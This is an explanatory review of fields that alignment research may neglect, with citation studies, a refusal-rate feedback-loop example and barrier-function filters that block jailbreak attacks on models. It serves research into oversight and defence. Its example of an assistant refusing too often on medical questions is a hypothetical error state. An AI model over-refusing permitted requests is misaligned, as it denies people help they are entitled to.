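# Disciplines that alignment research has neglected and what they could contribute

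## What counts as a discipline that alignment research neglects

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. Many of its problems resemble ones that engineers, statisticians and economists have studied for much longer. A discipline is neglected if alignment papers rarely cite or use its results on a problem that alignment research also faces.

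People have advised alignment researchers to borrow from other disciplines for about as long as the field has existed. An early research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), listed among related efforts the community that studies cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software acts on the physical world. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) recommended that AI safety adopt methods from more established sciences, including software verification. Critics still complain that the field has borrowed too little. Judging that complaint requires some idea of what alignment researchers do.

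### The work itself

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The word covers several aims, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that a step towards alignment in one sense can be a step backwards in another.

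The principal training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers first train a reward model, which learns from a limited set of human comparisons to score answers in people's place; *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a plain account of the procedure. If the reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), the usual assumption is that a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

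P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

People are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The formula for these chances is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which statisticians and psychologists worked out in the 1950s. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) connects the rest of the method to similarly familiar statistics. So alignment research's main tool already contains an import, a result taken from one field and used in another.

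Safety evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after its release. In red-teaming, a type of safety evaluation, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026), a problem that grows as models become more capable. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who might not have settled the question alone decides between them. In experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved through debate, while weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting,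 GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Debate remains largely a research method, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Interpretability accounted for 34.9%, red-teaming for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%. Machine-learning and language-processing venues published 97.1% of the papers, and about 1% of the papers studied people. These figures cover safety, which is broader than alignment, and a paper at a machine-learning conference may still draw on control theory or psychology. But a measurement theorist or a reliability engineer would not normally attend those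 conferences or review for them.

### Three tests of neglect

Almost any field is relevant to AI in some way, so it is easy to claim that alignment research neglects one. Three tests set a stricter standard for that claim and make it easier to check.

One criterion is that the discipline has results on a problem with the same structure as a problem in alignment. For example, a heater that responds to a slow thermometer overshoots because it acts on an old reading. A developer may likewise correct a model in response to complaints that arrive weeks late. Both cases involve a changing system, a delayed measurement and a correction, so one can ask whether the assumptions behind a theorem about the heater also hold for the model. A comparison between AI and an ant colony may suggest ideas, but no result about the colony can be applied to AI until someone matches up the parts in this way.

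Alignment papers must also rarely use those results. A paper uses a result when it relies on it, for instance to set a sample size or rule out a design. Citation counts are only a rough guide to use, because a paper can mention a result as related literature without relying on it, or rely on it without knowing its original name. How often researchers describe their work as interdisciplinary is a worse guide. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that researchers often call value alignment an interdisciplinary challenge, and it collected a long list of subjects that someone has applied to it, but the typical paper could still use none of them. Statistics is not neglected by this standard, since every reward model of the kind described above depends on it.

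The last test is whether using a discipline's results would change what researchers do. They might run a different experiment, or withdraw a claim that their data cannot support. This test is the hardest to apply because it concerns something that has not happened. The best available evidence is a case in which someone applied the discipline to an AI system and reached a different answer from standard practice.

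Five disciplines are good candidates under these tests, and each of them meets alignment research at one of the activities above.

| Discipline | Its question | Where alignment researchers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory | How can feedback steer a changing system when measurements come late or contain errors? | Correcting a model during training and after release |
| Measurement theory | What attribute does a test score reflect? | Safety evaluations |
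| Mechanism design | Which rules make honesty the best course for participants with goals of their own? | Debate and other forms of oversight |
| Reliability engineering | What do successful tests and backup safeguards establish about rare failures? | Decisions to release a model |
| Inverse problems | When do observed effects point to a single cause? | Inferring preferences or goals from behaviour |

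Control theory here means the mathematics of feedback. It differs from "AI control", the alignment community's name for safeguards around a model that its developers do not trust.

These five disciplines are included partly because each has a central result precise enough to state, work through with numbers and compare with evidence from AI systems. This criterion biases the choice against fields such as anthropology and political theory. They may have just as much to offer, but it is much harder to tell when one of their findings concerns a problem with the same structure as one in alignment. The five are not equally neglected, and a discipline can leave the list quickly once a few research groups take it up.

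### Who has made the charge

The most direct version is *Alignment Gaps*, a forum post by an employee of the telecommunications company Ericsson. It takes four topics, loosely based on a March 2024 alignment course, and looks for the closest academic research to each. It concludes that alignment preprints (papers released before peer review) often fail to cite highly relevant peer-reviewed work that goes by other names. Interpretability papers omit formal verification, which proves mathematically that every input in one set leads to an output in another. The original debate proposal omits an older literature on argument games. Work on value alignment makes little use of computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The post finds an exception in its fourth topic, cooperative AI, which concerns cooperation among several agents for the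 good of humanity. The exception is an agenda paper that surveys game theory and multi-agent research properly.

The author suggests several reasons for this neglect. Some of the academic work predates the topic of alignment and its vocabulary. Some writers do not know of this work or leave it out on purpose, while others cite a neighbouring field but dismiss it after a shallow look. As a result, according to the author, researchers reinvent existing work, miss the chance to build on it and deny credit to those who did it first.

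The post is slight evidence, as its author acknowledges. The author did a quick search and admits a bias towards formal methods, especially argumentation, and a weaker knowledge of machine learning. The post contains no count of papers. It can show that gaps exist where the author looked, but not how common they are.

Its first example, verification, also shows that a real gap can matter less than it seems. The author reports, from a personal communication, that current verification tools can check networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds. Bengio and colleagues judge that mathematical proofs of safety do not yet scale to large models, and add that such proofs assume models will be used under the same conditions in which they were tested. A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves, and nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "does not manipulate its users".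 Verification may deserve a paragraph in an interpretability paper, but for now it would probably change little in how researchers study the largest models.

A better documented case comes from within interpretability. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied the insides of language models. Researchers in language processing had done this since about 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. A second group, many of them from the alignment community, turned to language models around 2021 under the name "mechanistic interpretability" and published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe review the methods one by one and find that the second group reinvented several that the first already had.

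One of those methods was the probe, a small classifier used to detect some property from a model's internal state. The older group had learned that, in badly designed experiments, probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers who don't know this may omit the necessary control condition and report a false discovery, which is the kind of consequence the last test requires. Both authors had published in the older community, so they are not neutral, though they credit the newer group with much of the field's popularity and report that the two groups were growing closer.

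In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, using questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. They found that most of the papers never define values and use "preferences" in their place. They added the question of whether a paper defined values only after noticing how few did. They sampled papers that cite four influential works, three of which are about training models from human preferences. An emphasis on preferences was therefore to be expected, but the sampling makes it harder to explain the missing definitions.

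*List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research*, a post by the researcher Nora Ammann, suggests fields that alignment research could draw on, including evolutionary biology, linguistics, political theory and institutional design. Ammann calls cybernetics and control systems "straightforwardly relevant" and would like a synthesis from someone who also knows the state of alignment research. Ammann warns that the list is neither comprehensive nor authoritative and reflects what she happened to come across. Some entries are already familiar to alignment researchers, and Ammann says information theory is "hardly news" to them. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but it wasn't meant as evidence that these fields are neglected.

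The other proposal, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, goes much further. Its author wants teams on the model of the Santa Fe Institute, where specialists from different fields work on shared problems, and lists dozens of relevant disciplines, including control theory, mechanism design and reliability engineering. Neither this list nor Ammann's has an entry for measurement theory or inverse problems. The author also objects that researchers put too much emphasis on studying AI by analogy with unrelated sciences and give too little attention to directly applicable theories, such as control theory.

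The post estimates that fewer than ten active safety researchers, and possibly none, deeply understand the state of the art in most of the listed disciplines. But the author also says that nobody could keep up with more than a handful of them. If that is right, the number would be close to zero in any field, so it is weak evidence that alignment research neglects these disciplines. It would be more useful to know how many safety researchers know control theory or reliability engineering well, and whether they work on the projects that need it.

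### Two replies

One reader of *Alignment Gaps* answered that the complaint sometimes resembled asking why a paper on human psychology cited no work on mice. The reader wrote that psychologists should know mouse research exists, but that not every paper needs a paragraph about it, and that a paper on deep neural networks can reasonably leave out the interpretability of decision trees. The reader was less sure about work on preferences, which is more like engineering, where the question is which earlier attempts a new solution should be compared with.

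*Alignment Gaps* asks only that researchers search briefly for closely related work, its author replied. If they find any, they can mention it, argue that it does not apply, or try it and show where it fails.

The mouse comparison shows that a missing citation doesn't prove a loss. Anyone who alleges neglect has to show that the two problems share a structure and that the older result would make a difference. But the comparison is no reason to dismiss cases where the object of study is the same, such as formal verification of deep networks or the earlier probing research on language models. If such work is useless for alignment, someone has to explain why, as the author's middle option requires.

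Another commenter suspected that academics distrust safety researchers in turn. There is some evidence of ignorance on both sides, if not of distrust. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 58% of respondents did not know the term scalable oversight, and about 63% did not know instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would seek the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Respondents who worried more about AI risk were slightly less familiar with concepts from machine learning and engineering.

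A different reply is that universities already contribute far more to AI safety than the usual counts allow. Another forum post made this argument with figures from around 2019 and 2020. It put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the share of their work that bears on long-term safety as

relevant share = (C × a × b) + (S × b).

C is the share of research that aims at greater capabilities, and S is the share that aims at the safety of present systems. A fraction a of capabilities work also serves present safety, and a fraction b of present safety work carries over to much more advanced systems. Even assuming that academic work was 80% less effective per unit than dedicated work, the author concluded that academia's contribution was of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's.

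Invented values show why such a small share can be enough. If C is 80%, a and S are 5% each, and b is 10%, the relevant share is 0.9%. Among 90,000 academics, that is 810 people, or 162 after the discount. The post counted 94 people who had written on the main alignment forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time. But the estimate is proportional to b, for which neither the post nor its critics had a measurement. Lowering b to 1% would reduce the 162 people to 16. The post conceded that if short-term and long-term safety were really separate problems, the contribution would fall to nearly nothing. Several alignment researchers replied that the discount should be steeper, because the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. One guessed that the dedicated community was doing about 70% of the work by value.

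The 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* show that the headcounts are long out of date. The size of the alignment community is still a poor measure of how much relevant research exists. But the charge of neglect is about whether alignment researchers use that research, and it would be more serious if they left a large body of it unread. The estimate also covers only academics in technical AI, leaving out the control engineers, test theorists and reliability specialists whose results alignment research may have neglected.

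## What citation and co-authorship data show

The complaints described so far come from people who know one part of the literature well and found gaps there. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, covers far more papers in much less detail. Researchers count how often papers in one field cite papers in another, or how often members of two communities co-author papers. Several such studies cover the fields around alignment, one covers AI safety and AI ethics, and a very small one covers alignment itself.

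### Citations to other fields

Much of the research behind today's chatbots comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced about 3.1 million citations from 76,745 papers in this field and another 1.8 million citations to those papers. A classifier sorted the cited and citing papers into 23 broad fields, such as medicine, linguistics and engineering.

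To measure how widely the citations spread, they proposed a Citation Field Diversity Index. If p_f is the share of citations that goes to field f, then

index = 1 − Σ p_f²,

where the sum runs over all the fields. The index is 0 when every citation goes to one field and comes close to 1 when the citations spread evenly over many. It equals the chance that two citations, each drawn at random from the whole list, belong to different fields.

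Two invented papers with ten references each illustrate the index. The first cites eight works of computer science, one of linguistics and one of psychology, so its index is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34. The second cites four works of computer science, three of linguistics, two of mathematics and one of psychology, so its index is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70.

The index for language technology's outgoing citations fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08. Computer science received about 54% of these citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Outgoing citations are better evidence of neglect than incoming ones because they show what the field's own researchers read, while incoming citations show who reads the field. The headline result is a larger fall, from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the detailed results give 0.31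 as the figure for incoming citations.

Language-technology papers also increasingly cite one another, with such citations rising from 5% of the total in 1980 to 40% in 2020. Part of this rise is to be expected, since a young field has little work of its own to cite at first. By 2022 the share had only reached the average for the 23 fields, though most of those are far broader than language technology. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that the field's growth may have contributed, but point out that other growing fields did not show the same trend.

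A high index shows that a paper's reference list is varied, but not whether the paper used the works it cites, and this matters when judging neglect. Suppose the first invented paper replaced its references to linguistics and psychology with two works on control theory, which count as engineering. Its index would fall from 0.34 to 0.32, even if its whole method were based on those two works and the earlier references had only been mentioned in passing in the introduction.

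*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period, from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones refer most to mathematics and computer science. Frank and colleagues also report that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. That trend is relevant to measurement theory, much of which psychologists developed to interpret mental tests. It has no obvious relevance to control theory or reliability engineering, and a shift towards mathematics might even have made results from those fields easier for AI researchers to read.

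One study appears to contradict the finding that AI research is turning inward. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that reliance on outside disciplines had grown. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, and sorted references into subfields instead of broad fields. A reference list split evenly between artificial intelligence and computer vision would score 0.69 on this measure (with natural logarithms), but 0 on the index of Wahle and colleagues, because both subjects belong to computer science. Both studies can therefore be right, since AI researchers may be citing a wider range of computing while citing relatively less work from other fields. The studies also cover different conferences and periods, so the choice of measure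 may not explain all of the disagreement.

Even neighbouring branches of AI cite one another less than one might expect. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) built SciTraj, a corpus of 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. They divided the number of links between two communities by the number expected if community made no difference, so a score of 1 means no preference. For 2022 to 2024, each community linked to itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected.

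Software inferred those links, largely from the similarity of the papers' texts. When Muntakim and colleagues repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations, the scores were somewhat lower, ranging from 1.99 to 2.26. For a community that wrote 30% of the papers, a score of 2.1 would mean that about 63% of its citations went to its own papers. Language researchers cited vision papers at only 0.06 times the expected rate, but vision researchers cited machine learning papers slightly more than expected (1.12 times).

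SciTraj contains only these three communities, so a reference to a control theory textbook would not appear in it. Within the corpus, researchers mostly cite their own community, even where the others use similar methods. It seems reasonable to infer that they cite more distant disciplines even less, but the corpus has no data on this. Distance is also not the only factor, since all three fields use mathematics heavily.

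### Citations to older work

Many central results in the five disciplines are decades old, so alignment researchers could miss them if they habitually cite only recent work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) measured the age of citations in 20 fields, meaning the number of years between a paper's publication and that of the work it cites. It used samples from a database of about 240 million papers. Natural language processing had the lowest mean age of the 20, at 9.4 years. The mean was 9.6 years for machine learning, 11.5 for mathematics and 14.9 for history.

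In language processing, the share of citations that went to work more than ten years old fell by 12.8% from its peak in 2015, and in machine learning by 5.5%. The average across the 20 fields fell by 2.2% from a later peak.

A fast-growing field has more recent papers to cite, which could produce the same pattern without any loss of interest in older work. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) studied about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields and found that the average age of references in AI papers fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They attributed the fall to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge and saw no need to diagnose a bias.

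Wahle and colleagues disagreed, because they still found a 10.4% decline in mean citation age in language processing after adjusting for the number of papers. But their adjustment divides the mean citation age by the logarithm of that number, so growth alone can lower the result. If a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while its mean citation age stayed at ten years, the adjusted age would still fall by about a quarter. The citation ages are well measured, but the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

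When language researchers cite mathematics or linguistics, the cited work is about 13 years old on average, but when they cite engineering it is only 4.1 years old. They are evidently willing to read old papers in some subjects. Most of the engineering they cite is probably not the classic work on feedback or machine reliability, although an average of 4.1 years could still include a few such references.

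Old results can also stay in use without being cited. Once a method is in textbooks, researchers often use it and cite a recent tutorial, or nothing. The formula behind reward models dates from the 1950s, and a developer can train a reward model correctly without reading the original papers. Citation counts miss this kind of use, especially for the most widely used results.

### Who writes with whom

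Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied safety research directly, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (fairness, accountability, privacy and similar topics). Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using the keywords in all of each author's papers.

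They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, joining any two who had written together. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within safety or within ethics. For safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both, which suggests that the calculation treats authors who had worked on both subjects differently. This matters because, by the study's own labels, these authors made up 51% of the network.

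To test how much the network depends on a few people, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. The paper's summary says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the results section reports this as a finding about authors.

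This apparent fragility would be much the same in almost any scientific community, because a few prolific people write with many others. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. The difference between the shuffled and actual figures is statistically significant but very small, so almost all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a division between safety and ethics.

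Another test, which measured how many pairs of researchers were linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, gives clearer evidence of separation. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were linked, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were linked, slightly less than the share between the two communities, while the figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%. At seven steps, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

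Roytburg and Miller infer from these results that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data support the claim that the two groups tend to write separately, but can't establish why. People who work on different questions would tend to write separately even without a barrier. Co-authorship also doesn't measure influence, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A safety researcher can learn a great deal from an ethics paper without meeting its author, and co-authors who divide up a paper may learn little from each other.

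AI ethics is also not one of the five disciplines. The two communities study the same systems and publish at some of the same conferences. If collaboration is limited even between them, it may well be rarer with the five disciplines, but Roytburg and Miller did not look for engineers, economists or test theorists among the authors.

### A pilot study of ten papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026), who argues that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence, coded two small samples of alignment papers for their research practices. An audit of eight papers mainly tested a scoring scheme, and a pilot study of ten estimated how common certain practices are. The pilot covered four papers on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit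 or an external red-teaming study of its central claim.

Ten papers are very few. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. For a sample of n papers with no positive cases, the method Navaie used gives an upper limit of

3.84 / (n + 3.84),

so thirty papers without a single case would still leave room for a true share of about 11%. The interval also allows only for chance in the choice of papers. Navaie was the sole coder, so the pilot gives no indication of how often a second reader would have disagreed. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress.

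Navaie takes the upper limit as enough to show that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that a replication normally appears after the paper it tests, so a new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own main claim. An outside audit could be done before the paper appears, so its absence is more informative. Measuring how often other teams check alignment results would require examining the later work that cites each paper.

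More encouragingly, nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. The four that reported worst-case or adversarial results were the papers on red-teaming and robustness, where such testing is the subject. These results do not measure the use of other disciplines. Independent checking is routine in safety engineering, for example, but a paper could cite that field extensively and still have had no outside check.

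### The missing count

No one appears to have published a count of how often alignment papers cite control theory, measurement theory, mechanism design, reliability engineering or the study of inverse problems. Existing surveys of the literature covered other things. *Whose Safety?* sorted its 2,182 papers by topic and venue. An earlier survey, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), *AI safety*, searched publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019 and counted topics, journals and keywords. Fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms ranked among the most common techniques in its results, so the search included much work that few people would now call alignment. Juric and colleagues also remarked that a good deal of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints and blogs, which made reinvention more likely, but they did not count any cases of it.

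The missing study would be feasible. It would need a random sample of alignment papers, including forum posts and company reports, because conference proceedings omit much of the field's early work. The sample would have to be far larger than the pilot's. If 5% of alignment papers cited control theory, a sample of 30 would include none about one time in five. Estimating a 5% share to within 2.5 percentage points would require about 290 papers.

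Software could extract the references, but people would have to check how it classified them. The classifier in the 2023 language-technology study was 86% accurate, which is adequate for large fields but far too inaccurate for small ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are to control theory. A classifier that wrongly assigns 1% of the others to control theory will add about ten false ones, so about half of the references it puts in that field will be mistakes. Searching for known textbooks and specialist journals, such as *Automatica* for control theory or *Psychometrika* for measurement, would reduce the errors. The coders would also have to look for results that appear without a citation or under another name.

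They would then grade how each paper uses the reference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of relations between AI ethics and AI safety, offers a partial model. Its instructions to a language model distinguish three kinds of paper: those that only share a topic with the other field, those that cite it in passing, and those whose central subject is the relationship between the two fields. For the five disciplines, the most important distinction would be whether a paper relies on a result or only mentions it.

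Even a very low count would not show that anyone had missed something useful. To estimate the loss, specialists from each discipline would have to read a sample of the papers that did not use their field and name any result from it that would have changed the experiment or the conclusion. Because specialists may overrate their own subject, an alignment researcher should also examine each suggestion. Where the data are public, the two could redo the analysis to see whether the answer changes.

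## Control theory: feedback, delay and staying inside a safe region

Control engineers measure what a system does, compare that with a target and use the difference to choose the next correction. Control theory gives conditions under which these repeated corrections bring the system to its target, and conditions under which they drive it further away.

### A loop with an AI system in it

Suppose a company's policy is that its assistant should refuse 40% of the requests in a test set of borderline cases, and an audit finds that it refuses 50%. The error is 10 percentage points, and a negative error would mean that the assistant refuses too few. The developer responds with extra training or new instructions, then repeats the audit.

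A system's state is everything about its present condition that affects its future behaviour. The developer's correction is the input, and the audit result is the output. Feedback makes the input depend on the output. The feedback loop is stable, in the sense used here, if an error dies away over successive rounds.

An assistant can get a good audit result while in a bad state. Suppose its refusal rate is 10 points too high on medical questions and 10 points too low on questions about weapons, and the audit reports only the average of the two errors. The reported error is zero and will stay at zero as long as neither error changes. Such a system is not observable, because its outputs over time do not determine its state. If the weapons error halved by itself before the next audit, the average would rise to 2.5 points, and a developer who knew that the error had halved could calculate both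 errors from the two audit results.

Controllability, the corresponding property of inputs, means that some sequence of inputs can bring the system from any state to any other. If an instruction to refuse less lowered the refusal rates on both topics equally, it could never close the gap between two lasting errors. The developer would need a correction that affects one topic more than the other.

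Two recent reviews describe RLHF as a loop of this kind. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), the language model is the system under control, and a learning algorithm adjusts it using feedback from the reward model. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar description and traces the term "reinforcement learning" to 1960s work on adaptive control and pattern recognition. So RLHF partly descends from control theory, although developers can use it without proving anything about stability.

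### Late measurements

Let e(t) be the error in round t, and suppose that each correction removes k times the measured error. Engineers call k the gain. If the measurement is current, then

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t).

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the gain, so the error shrinks toward zero for any gain between 0 and 2. A gain of 1.2 overcorrects, but each round still shrinks the error to a fifth of its size.

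Now suppose the audit takes one round to arrive, so that the developer corrects the error of the round before:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1).

Substituting e(t) = λ^t into this equation gives λ² − λ + k = 0. For gains above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings are multiplied by √k each round. The loop is therefore stable only for gains between 0 and 1. At k = 1.2, the swings grow by about 10% a round.

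The table starts from an error of 10 points, which had also been 10 points in the round before.

| Round | k = 1.2, current audit | k = 1.2, audit one round late | k = 0.25, audit one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −10.1 | 0.4 |
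| 8 | 0.0 | −25.5 | 0.2 |

The trouble in the third column begins after round 1. The assistant already refuses slightly too little, but the developer's latest audit still shows an error of 10 points, so the developer lowers the refusal rate by another 12 points.

The ideal gain is 1 with a current audit, which removes the whole error at once, and 1/4 with the late audit. Longer delays also lower the gain at which the system becomes unstable. For a delay of d rounds, the gain must stay below 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)), which is about 0.62 for two rounds and 0.35 for four.

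These results suggest that a developer who relies on late audits should make smaller corrections or speed up the audits. Strengthening a correction because the last one seems to have failed is particularly risky, since the latest audit may predate that correction. The developer could also keep a record of recent corrections and subtract their expected effect from the latest audit result. If the developer could predict that effect exactly, the loop would perform as well as one with no delay.

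The equation simplifies real retraining, where a correction may have twice the intended effect or none, and may change behaviours that the audit does not cover. It is more useful for making predictions than for describing any company's practice. If late audits and strong corrections were causing trouble, successive versions of a model would swing between too strict and too lax. In the example, a full cycle would take about six rounds. A developer with dated records of audits and corrections could look for that pattern. Safety engineers also use diagrams of such feedback loops for hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm.

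### Barrier functions

Even a stable loop can pass through bad states before it settles. Where a single bad state would do serious harm, engineers can use barrier functions to ensure the system never enters it.

A barrier function h gives every state x a number that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller may choose only inputs for which

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − g) h(x(t)),

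where g lies between 0 and 1. Applying the rule t times gives h(x(t)) ≥ (1 − g)^t h(x(0)), so a system that starts in the safe region cannot leave it. Suppose h is a car's distance from a wall, the car is 10 metres away and g is 0.2. The car may cover at most 2 metres in the next step and 1.6 in the one after, and ten steps later it is still more than a metre from the wall. Setting g to 0 forbids any approach, while setting it to 1 forbids only crossing the boundary.

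The rule works only if every safe state has at least one permitted input. A fast car a metre from the wall may have no such input, because its brakes are too weak. Distance alone is then a poor choice of h, and the engineer needs a function that also accounts for speed.

A barrier function usually works inside a safety filter, which leaves the ordinary controller's commands alone unless they would break the rule, and then changes them as little as possible. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models inside control systems, describes filters that adjust a model's command before a machine carries it out. An engineer can often write h for a robot arm from measured distances, but nobody can measure the distance to a harmful sentence so directly.

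### Steering a model as it writes

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applied the idea to text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The paper's filter removes every candidate that would break the barrier rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose h is now 0.5 and g is 0.6, so the next value of h must be at least 0.2. Three candidates with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would bring h to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The filter removes the first and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%.

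A fuller version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with the aim of producing positive text. It defined h as an existing sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". The prompts were the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because they scored as positive but the unfiltered model continued them in a non-positive way. The model added up to 30 tokens to each prompt, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results from 0 to 1. The table converts the paper's settings, which use γ for 1 − g.

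| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| g = 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| g = 0.8 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| g = 0.6 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| g = 0.4 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 335 | 0.135 |
| g = 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| g = 0 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

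The filter made the text more positive, but slightly less natural and slightly slower to generate. At g = 1, the barrier rule only rejects tokens that would make h negative, which is an ordinary threshold and needs no control theory. Values of g from 0.2 to 0.8 make the rule stricter, but the ratings were much the same as with the threshold. With 50 openings and no error bars, the experiment does not show that the barrier rule improved on the threshold.

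When g = 0, h is never allowed to fall. In one text produced at this setting, the classifier's score kept rising while the text stopped making sense. The text began "I agree with you on" and ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

Miyaoka and Inoue also tried checking three tokens at a time, because a sentence that begins badly can still end well. They compared this with a method that generates several candidates and keeps the best. With two candidates, 30% of that method's texts were not positive, while all of the filter's texts were. With five candidates, both methods produced only positive texts. The filter accepts only text that satisfies h, so its perfect result would be guaranteed if the same classifier also judged the texts.

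*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the control method itself can help. It applies the barrier inside the model, to the numbers that one layer produces as it processes text. It trains small networks to tell safe internal states from unsafe ones, using answers to 320 harmful requests, and holds back 80 other requests for testing. When a new state falls outside the learned safe region, a formula moves it back towards that region with the smallest change that meets the barrier rule.

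Across nine kinds of attack, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Tran and colleagues also tested variants that used the learned barrier only to detect trouble and then applied older, fixed corrections. These variants were much less effective, which suggests that the barrier helped by choosing the correction as well as by detecting trouble.

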